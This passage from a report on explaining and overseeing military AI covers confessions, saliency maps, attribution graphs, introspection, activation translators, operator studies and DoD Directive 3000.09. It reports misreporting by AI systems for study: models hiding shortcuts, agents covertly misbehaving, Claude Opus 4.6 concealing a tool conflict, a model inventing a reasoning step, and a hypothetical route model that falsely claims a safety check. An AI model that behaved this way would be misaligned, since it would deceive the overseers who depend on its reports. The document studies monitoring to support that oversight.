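A different kind of training, which rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, may help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, base this reward on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose reasoning other training had made less monitorable. However, reasoning can be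 informative about an answer without giving its cause. If the route model wrote "I will choose C" as its first line, the text would be highly informative about the output but would leave out the major.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate "confession" on request after answering, as Joglekar, Chen and colleagues describe in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. In the confession, the model reports whether it broke any instructions or policies while producing its latest response.

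VentureBeat explains that in ordinary reinforcement learning, developers reward a mixture of qualities such as correctness, style and safety, and a model can learn to hide shortcuts that would reduce its reward. The researchers therefore scored the confession separately, and only for honesty.

Suppose the depot requires the route model to check the bridge limits. The model skips the check but reports having done it, and a grader that doesn't notice awards the answer 10 points. If that grader also read a confession, it might take all 10 points away, so training would discourage confessing. If the confession is scored separately, the answer keeps its 10 points and an honest confession earns, say, 2 more. Confessing then earns the higher total, provided that the confession's grader can recognise an honest one.

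In the tests by Joglekar and colleagues, the model often confessed to faults that its main answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. OpenAI regards the method as a proof of concept, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025). Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to file a report when they covertly misbehaved, which cut GPT-4.1's rate of undetected successful attacks from 56 percent to 6 percent (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, 2026).

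Confessions are most useful for showing people where to look. If the route model reports that it skipped the bridge check, an engineer can confirm this in the log of the data it requested. A confession that reports no violations is less informative, because the model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. For example, it might have misread the limit as 30 tonnes and mistakenly report that it followed every instruction. Like any report written afterwards, a confession may also be wrong about why the model broke a rule.

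## Can measurements inside a model check its explanations?

Written reasoning and confessions are text that a model produces, so researchers have also looked for evidence in the calculations inside the network. Much of the early work concerned image recognition, which many military systems depend on. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If the supply truck's classifier mistakes loose cloth for people, the classifiers in all identical trucks probably do too.

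### Which pixels mattered?

A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced a network's classification of an image. For the truck's detour, the map might show a bright patch over the trailing strip of cloth. An engineer replaying the decision would then know which part of the image to blank out first.

The simplest maps use gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Suppose a toy classifier takes only two pixels as input, and its person score is 0.6 times the brightness of the first minus 0.1 times the brightness of the second. The gradients are 0.6 and −0.1, so the first pixel appears six times as strongly on the map.

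In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, neither map can show how the trained network recognised the bird.

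| Type of map | How the software computes it | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient at each pixel | Map changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Takes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels | Map changed substantially |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Map looked similar, but its positive and negative values were scrambled |
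| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values while working back through the layers | Map barely changed |

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no training. They seemed convincing because they outlined the right object.

The gradient × input maps kept their shape for a different reason. A black pixel has a value of zero, so its product with the gradient is zero whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up on the map even when the network has learned nothing about digits.

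In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a network could learn them only by memorising each image. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compare the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stayed the same after that, it could not have explained how the scans related to the correct diagnoses.

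Later studies have qualified these results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the failures may come from the test images rather than the methods. For example, if each image contains a single object, maps from very different networks may all highlight it. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), guided backpropagation passed a similar test on chest conditions. The maps it produced with trained and random weights resembled each other less than the maps of two randomly chosen images did.

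An army therefore can't rely on a published list of good methods and should run the check on its own classifier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the check a necessary condition, so a map can pass and still be wrong. Even a correct map shows only where the important pixels are. It could show that the strip of cloth raised the person score, but not whether the network treated the strip as an arm.

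### A simple model that imitates a complex one

Engineers can also train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate a complex one, then study the surrogate. For the truck, they could run the driving software on thousands of saved situations, record its choices, and fit a decision tree to those choices. A decision tree is an easy-to-follow flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is more than 20 centimetres tall.

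The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original. Suppose engineers test the tree on 10,000 situations. In 100 of them, a person is lying under a blanket and the truck would drive on. The tree wrongly predicts a detour in all 100, and it also mispredicts what the truck would do in 100 harmless situations.

| Situations | Number | Tree agrees with truck | Fidelity |
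|---|---|---|---|
| Person under a blanket | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 9,900 | 9,800 | 99% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

A commander who read this tree would conclude that the truck avoids people under blankets, although it would drive over all of them. The 98 percent figure is correct, but it mostly describes empty roads and harmless objects.

Engineers can avoid this problem by reporting fidelity separately for dangerous situations, if they know which situations are dangerous and have enough examples. Even if the tree matched the truck in all 100 blanket cases, some doubt would remain. If the two differed in 3 percent of such cases overall, a sample of 100 would still show no difference about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100).

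Even perfect agreement would not prove that the two models work the same way. If every large object in the test images were dark, a tree that used size could match a network that responded to darkness. The two would disagree about a large, pale object. Engineers would also have to refit the tree after each learning update.

### Tracing a calculation through the network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a surrogate that imitates the model's internal steps as well as its answers. A single neuron in a language model is hard to interpret because it often has several unrelated roles. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.

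For a given prompt, software then draws an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and their influence on one another. Researchers remove the weak links and group similar features. The graph also includes "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those.

The researchers used this method to find the two paths by which the model added 36 and 59. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a final 6 and a final 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95. The researchers drew a second graph for the conversation in which the model's explanation described carrying the 1, and found the same features active. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned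 to add by a separate process.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it gives only a hypothesis about the real one. The researchers test this hypothesis by suppressing a group of features in the real model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The rough size was still right but the last digit was wrong, as one would expect if separate paths produced them. In another test, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the model's Texas features with California ones. The model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

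Such tests can also support a model's explanation. Given the symptoms of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, and said her symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. This is good evidence that the stated reason influenced the answer.

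In another case, the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from a target answer and, in its written reasoning, invented an intermediate result that would lead to it. A hint test can show that reasoning left out an influence, but the graph also showed how the model made up the false step.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a calculation that matters for safety, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

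A trained person usually needs an hour or two to understand a graph, and longer to test it. An accident investigator could spend that time on one decision, but a depot could not spend it on every route.

### Can a model detect its own internal states?

If a model could observe its own internal activity, its explanations would deserve more trust. Lindsey tested whether Claude models can do this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025) by inserting concepts into their internal activity. To find the pattern for "dust", for example, he asked a model to talk about dust, recorded its activations (the numbers its layers compute) and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it had noticed anything.

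The model succeeded only if it gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before using the word for that concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own output.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. None of the released models that Lindsey tested, including Opus 4.1, raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, raised many false alarms. Models that had been through only the first stage of training succeeded no more often than they raised false alarms.

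With these figures, a positive report is far more informative than a negative one. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, Opus 4.1 would report about 20 injections, all of them real. It would also give 180 negative answers, and 80 of those, or 44 percent, would be wrong.

Even positive reports could mislead if real disturbances were rare. A hundred trials without a false alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If 10 of 10,000 runs had a real disturbance, the model would detect about 2 and, at that rate, raise about 100 false alarms.

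Another experiment showed that a model's account can depend on its internal state and still be false. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as its own choice. The model had used its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to write the word, so tampering with them led it to the wrong conclusion.

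In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also report moderate detection rates and no false positives, and they find that the ability comes largely from the later stages of training. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the researchers gave the model accurate information about how AI introspection works, its sensitivity rose from 0.3 percent to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percent. Measuring a model's activity directly may therefore reveal more than its denial does.

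*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), which tested a much smaller Llama model, asks whether injections might simply change which words a model tends to produce. Lindsey had checked one version of this idea and found that his injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its success.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can correctly report what decided its output, which is the ability a commander would need most. The route model might correctly report that it had represented Major Reed's preference but be wrong about whether that preference decided the route.

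### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers have also trained separate models to put activations into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two main designs. An activation oracle answers a question about a model's activations, such as which language the model is reading. A natural language autoencoder describes the activations without being given a question.

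*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder built from two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text. The second receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation. The text earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer, so training favours texts that carry information about the activation.

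The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The translations helped the researchers investigate a misleading report by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, and rigged the code tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which gave the user a false impression of where the number came from. The translations indicated that the model had worked out the answer before the tool returned its result, and an attribution graph supported this.

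Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the translations by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit words in the translation to mouse words. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, so the translation had picked up something that influenced the model's choice.

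Translations can also contain information that a model does not give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B to work out facts about documents, such as the writer's age group or native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with translations of its own activations than with the original documents.

But the translator can invent things. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The translation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four translators that Anthropic had released. Between 76 and 93 percent of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Even so, another model given only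 the translations correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of questions about the texts' properties. The translations often got the general subject right but the details wrong.

When Lek and colleagues trained translators themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The training rewards any text that helps the second model, whether or not it is true. Developers normally start a translator with plausible examples written by Claude, but in an experiment described in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the researchers asked Claude for false ones. After training, 99.3 percent of that translator's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a translator trained in the normal way.

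That experiment used a small model, and Anthropic's translator for Opus 4.6 was more accurate. About 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24 percent of its claims about details. All these figures cover claims about the input text, which researchers can check against the text itself. For claims about what the model was doing with the text, researchers have no known correct answers to compare against.

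*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the related problem that a translator may detect a real difference between two internal states and still describe it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used translations to detect when a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this. They correctly predicted that signs of suspicion would become less common when they made the prompts more realistic. But the signs would also have become less common if the model had only represented the prompts as artificial, without concluding that it was being tested.

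Translations are therefore better treated as leads than as findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to broad themes and to claims that recur at several points in a text. If translations of the route model's activations kept mentioning a senior officer, an engineer could delete Major Reed's line from the orders and run the model again. A change of route would be much stronger evidence than the translations that the line had influenced the model's choice.

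The method may also help people review software that learns. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a translator often still works after the model it was built for is lightly retrained. The researchers took models that others had retrained to conceal a secret word, translated the difference between the activations of the original and retrained versions, and recovered the word in most cases. A reviewer could look for what an update had taught the route model in the same way.

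The computation required limits how much of a model's work anyone can check this way. The translator generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For longer transcripts, reviewers have to choose which parts to examine and may miss important ones.

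## Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes?

An accurate explanation improves oversight only if it helps its reader make better decisions. The supply truck's explanations have at least three kinds of reader. The remote operator sees a proposed detour while the truck is moving and has seconds to accept or reject it. The commander reviews the whole run that evening and decides whether to give the truck the same job again. After an accident, an investigator may spend weeks finding out which part of the software failed.

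People reviewing a system's decisions can accept a wrong one, which is called overreliance, or reject a right one, which is called underreliance. An explanation that made people more likely to agree with the system regardless of whether it was right would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, so experiments need to measure both.

### DARPA's programme

According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, researchers often don't test explanation methods on the people who are supposed to understand them. DARPA built such tests into its Explainable AI programme, which it announced in 2016 and began in May 2017 on a four-year plan. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the goal as AI that can explain its reasons, state its strengths and weaknesses, and give people an idea of how it will behave in future. The explanations were for the people who depend on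 a system, not the engineers who build it.

The programme covered two problems. In data analytics, software recommends images or videos to an intelligence analyst, who has to pick out the useful ones from many false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends out an unmanned vehicle and later decides which tasks to trust it with. AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* reports that Gunning, who managed the programme, expected operators to want a debriefing when the vehicle came back. He also described a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. When researchers looked at which parts of the pictures it relied on, they found it was detecting snow, which appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky ones.

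Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan called for people to do the same task under four conditions:

- with the new system, but no explanations
- with the new system and an explanation of every decision
- with the new system and only part of each explanation
- with a leading conventional system that could not explain itself

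The first two conditions use the same software, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanations. The evaluators wanted to know how clear and useful people found the explanations, how well people could predict the system's behavior and do the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, summarises the results of studies with about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them guided by a researcher and the rest working on their own. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The slides don't give the size of any of these effects.

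In one study in the slides, software looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained its answers by showing similar images. Radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They understood the software better, but to catch its mistakes, a doctor also has to know when its answer is wrong.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the programme, concluded that developers need to tailor explanations closely to the situation. Experiments with people acting as operators in simulated military missions support this. Small changes to a display affected how well they judged the software's advice.

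### What operators need to see

A model from the US Army Research Laboratory divides what an operator might want to know about an autonomous system into three levels. The first is what the system is doing and plans to do, the second is why, and the third is what it predicts will happen and how certain the prediction is. Researchers have tested the model by showing some operators more levels than others.

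*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports one such experiment, in which participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, along with incoming intelligence messages, and Plan A was sometimes the wrong choice. The simplest display showed only the plan. A second added the software's reasons, as text and as a wheel whose wedges represented the factors. A third also showed the software's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

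*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, gives the results. The first row of this table follows from the increases it reports.

| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

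Participants got better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, so they were not simply agreeing more often. The reasons accounted for most of the improvement on good plans. On bad plans, the statements about uncertainty helped at least as much as the reasons. The extra information did not slow participants down or increase the workload they reported.

These results are encouraging, but the display always showed accurate information, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language model's written reasoning may not be accurate.

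An operator's mistakes also depend on how often the software is right. Suppose the truck makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good, and its operators behave like Mercado's participants:

| Operator | Good plans rejected | Bad plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the plan only | 22 | 4 or 5 |
| Sees the plan, reasons and uncertainty | 10 | 2 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 |

With the fullest display, the operator makes about 12 mistakes, slightly more than someone would make by accepting every plan without looking. The operator is still worth having if accepting a bad plan does more harm than rejecting a good one. Rejecting a good detour might delay the truck by 15 minutes, while accepting a bad decision to drive on might kill someone.

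Adding more information to an explanation does not always help people catch mistakes. In another experiment in Bhaskara's review, by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from headquarters. The software sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations. A third group saw the reason and the time of the report behind it. This group accepted more wrong recommendations than the second and did not do significantly better than the first.

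The age of a report can matter to an operator, since an hour-old report of fog may be out of date, but the display left people to work out what the age meant for the route. Bhaskara also suggests that too much information can make operators complacent. The group that accepted the fewest wrong recommendations gave its display the lowest score for usability and tended to trust the software least. An army that chose the display its operators liked best would probably have picked one that was worse for catching mistakes.

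None of this shows how much a military operator can take in within five seconds. Some researchers have suggested that an operator in a hurry needs only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this, and that it was unclear whether the benefits would hold under time pressure or a heavier workload.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

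Many earlier studies reported that people made better decisions when AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time.

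Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some saw both of these and an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, and gave a short argument for the AI's answer to the logic questions.

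People working alone were right 82 percent of the time on the beer reviews. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 percent of the time, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. When they also saw explanations of the AI's answer, they scored 88 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other two tasks, explanations also didn't help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence.

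The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to be right when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they also made people more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

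The logic questions are the closest of the three tasks to reading a language model's reasoning. One of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for each wrong answer, in the same style as the arguments for the right ones, so participants who got bad advice also got a well-written argument for it. Similarly, the supply depot's route model could choose a route because a major preferred it, then give a commander a fluent justification for that route.

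Bansal and colleagues tried to counter this by also explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because they still had to find the right answer themselves. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who got human-written explanations of this kind found the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

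These results seem to conflict with Turek's statement that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The difference may be due to the tasks. People took about 17 seconds to judge a beer review, so an explanation could save them very little work.

### Making checks cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. The researchers think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its own estimate by listing the ingredients. To check this explanation, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

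Suppose the depot's operator expects one route in 20 to be wrong, and a wrong route wastes 40 minutes. Accepting every route unchecked then wastes an average of 40 ÷ 20 = 2 minutes per route. Planning a route by hand takes 10 minutes, so it isn't worthwhile. Reading the explanation isn't worthwhile either if it's a page of text that takes 8 minutes to check. But if it's a map with the weak bridge marked that takes 20 seconds to check, looking at it every time saves time overall, as long as the map usually reveals the error.

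Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, as in the earlier research. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did paying people more for correct answers. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

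A maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can check a proposed path by following it, but a person score of 0.31 can't be checked that way. The truck could help the operator by showing the camera image with the trailing strip of cloth outlined, since a person might recognise a tarpaulin at a glance. If people can't quickly check any part of a decision, this theory gives little reason to expect an explanation to help.

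Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, such measures made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, so overall they did no better than people working without AI. They performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, much like the participants in the convoy experiment.

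Training people to look for faults can have a similar drawback. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, gave people a debugging exercise meant to teach them when to rely on an AI system. In their study of 234 people, the exercise reduced reliance on the system but did not make that reliance more appropriate, possibly because people had seen the system's weaknesses early on.

### Reviewing a mission afterwards

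A commander has more time than an operator but has to judge many decisions together. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of studies of this kind of review for DARPA's programme. In the first, 124 people watched an AI-controlled tank choose which of four areas to attack. They tried to predict each of 14 decisions, then saw what the AI had done. Some also saw a saliency map, some saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each action, and some saw both.

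Afterwards, participants wrote down how they thought the AI worked. Only those who had seen both kinds of explanation did significantly better than those who had seen none. In every group, how well people predicted the AI varied greatly from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to get better with practice. Dodge and colleagues suspected that people were spending their energy on working out how to study the explanations.

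They therefore adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army developed in the 1970s. For each decision, the reviewer states what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why, and writes down what to learn from it. Predicting the decision first is meant to stop people from passively accepting what the AI did.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on 65 people who had experience of strategy games but no training in AI. The participants watched an AI lose a game and saw a diagram of the moves it had considered, the replies it expected and its predicted chance of winning. Two of the AI's decisions contained ten known faults in total. One fault was a prediction that the opponent would have two units of a certain kind in the next round, although the opponent's only building for producing them could make just one per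 round.

Everyone saw the same explanations, but only 33 of the 65 followed the structured review.

| Average result | With structured review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a real fault | 18% | 12% |

The method nearly tripled the share of faults that people found, without any change to the explanations. Giving reviewers a good procedure may therefore be an easier way to improve oversight than designing a better explanation.

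Even so, people using the method missed more than three quarters of the faults, although they were working under good conditions. The researchers had told them that the AI would lose and that their job was to find problems, and had exaggerated the faults that were too small to notice easily. Participants could also spend up to 40 minutes on each decision. A commander reviewing a successful supply run would have less time per decision and no warning that anything was wrong.

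Investigators can do more with explanations because they have time to experiment. Turek's slides describe a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has secretly trained to give wrong answers when a certain pattern appears in an image. The tool generates images that suggest what the pattern might be, and the investigator tests the suspicious ones on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors working alone.

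### The arithmetic of review

People can examine only a small share of what a busy system does. Suppose a fleet of trucks makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are bad. A software filter catches 90 percent of the bad decisions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

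Only 9 of the 209 flagged decisions, or about 4 percent, are actually bad. The filter is still very useful, because at 5 minutes per decision, reviewing everything would take 833 hours a day, while reviewing the flagged decisions takes about 17. But a reviewer will typically dismiss more than 20 false alarms for every real problem, and may start to dismiss flags out of habit.

Published results can hide this problem. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) reports a system for detecting attacks on computer networks that caught 96.1 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8 percent of harmless activity. Of its alarms, 99.7 percent were real. These figures imply that about 86 percent of the test cases were attacks. If the trucks' filter had the same catch and false-alarm rates, it would produce about 10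 true alarms and 180 false ones a day, so only 5 percent of its alarms would be real. An army buying a filter should ask how common bad decisions were in the test data.

Explanations can help reviewers judge the flagged decisions. If reviewers performed like Mercado's participants with the simplest display, they would stop about 5 of the 9 bad decisions and wrongly block 48 of the 200 harmless ones. If the display also showed reasons and uncertainty, they would stop about 7 and wrongly block 22. Real reviewers might do worse, because they would see far more false alarms than true ones.

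The order of review also matters. Suppose 1,000 of the day's decisions involve a possible person in the road, and these include 5 of the 10 bad ones. The filter would flag about 24 of the 1,000, and 4 or 5 of those would be dangerous mistakes. A reviewer could check this group first, in about two hours, and leave the other 184 or so flags, where a mistake might only waste time, for later.

The system's uncertainty can also help to set priorities. Zhang and colleagues use one program that looks for threats and another that argues for caution. They calculate a score from how well the two agree and from the quality of the evidence and the explanation, and this score helps determine when to refer a decision to a person. But such a score is least useful for mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. If the truck gave a person in the road a debris score of 0.98, its output would not indicate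 any uncertainty.

A second filter could cut false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first but made its errors independently, it would flag about 8 of the 9 bad decisions and only 4 of the 200 harmless ones. But developers often train such filters on similar data, so the second would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

None of these measures would find the bad decision that the first filter missed. Reviewers need a random sample of the decisions it did not flag. A daily sample of 100 would take about 8 hours to review and would have only a 1 percent chance of including that one decision. Sampling is much more useful for detecting that the filter has stopped working. If a learning update changed the trucks' behaviour so that the filter missed 100 bad decisions a day, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 63 percent of the time. Over three days, the chance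 would rise to 95 percent, although reviewers would still have to recognise that the decision was bad.

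## What do defence rules require of adaptive software?

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). For the weapons it covers, the directive requires technology that staff can explain, data collection after a weapon enters service, and new tests after changes. It does not require a weapon to save the reasoning behind each decision, and its section on testing does not mention learning. The directive also doesn't apply to supply trucks, so it doesn't oblige an army to review a daily sample of their decisions.

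### Which systems the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, autonomous systems that are not weapons, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

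The truck is exempt from the directive because it carries no gun, although it weighs 24 tonnes and could kill someone its software misclassified as debris. Ordinary rules on buying and testing military equipment still apply. The directive would add requirements if the army mounted a gun on the truck and let software aim and fire it.

| Version of the truck | Does the directive apply? | Does it require senior approval? |
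|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | No | No |
| Gun fires only at drones attacking the truck; an operator can stop it | Yes | No |
| Gun can also select people as targets | Yes | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

The second version does not need senior approval because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against objects. It still has to meet the rules on design and testing. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the army could not avoid the final approval for the third version by calling the gun an experiment.

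### Staff must be able to explain the technology

The directive requires designers to choose appropriate technology and data sources for a weapon, and these must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This is the closest the directive comes to a rule on explanation, and it makes people responsible for explaining. The armed truck might satisfy the clause even if it had saved nothing about its decisions, provided an engineer could describe how its classifier was trained and how its planner applies the safety rule. A complete decision record would not be enough if nobody on the staff could interpret it.

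The clause also concerns technologies and data sources, not individual decisions. The word "auditable" comes closest to requiring a record of decisions, since an auditor needs something to inspect, but design documents and training data might be enough. How much is "appropriate" depends on the harm that could result if the weapon hit the wrong target or an intruder interfered with it. A gun that can fire at people should therefore meet a higher standard than one that fires only at drones.

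The directive doesn't define "explainable" or set a test for it. After the learning update of 11 April, engineers could explain the training procedure and, with some work, show which episodes had lowered the person score, but they couldn't say what each of the 5 million new weights contributed. Officials would have to judge whether that explanation was sufficient.

The rule on interfaces is more specific. Trained operators must find the interface easy to understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. For example, the interface might show which actions the operator must take and which the system will perform. The rule does not mention the system's reasons or uncertainty, although people in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues rejected more of the wrong plans when they could see both. An interface could probably comply with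 the directive while showing operators only the plan and the system's status.

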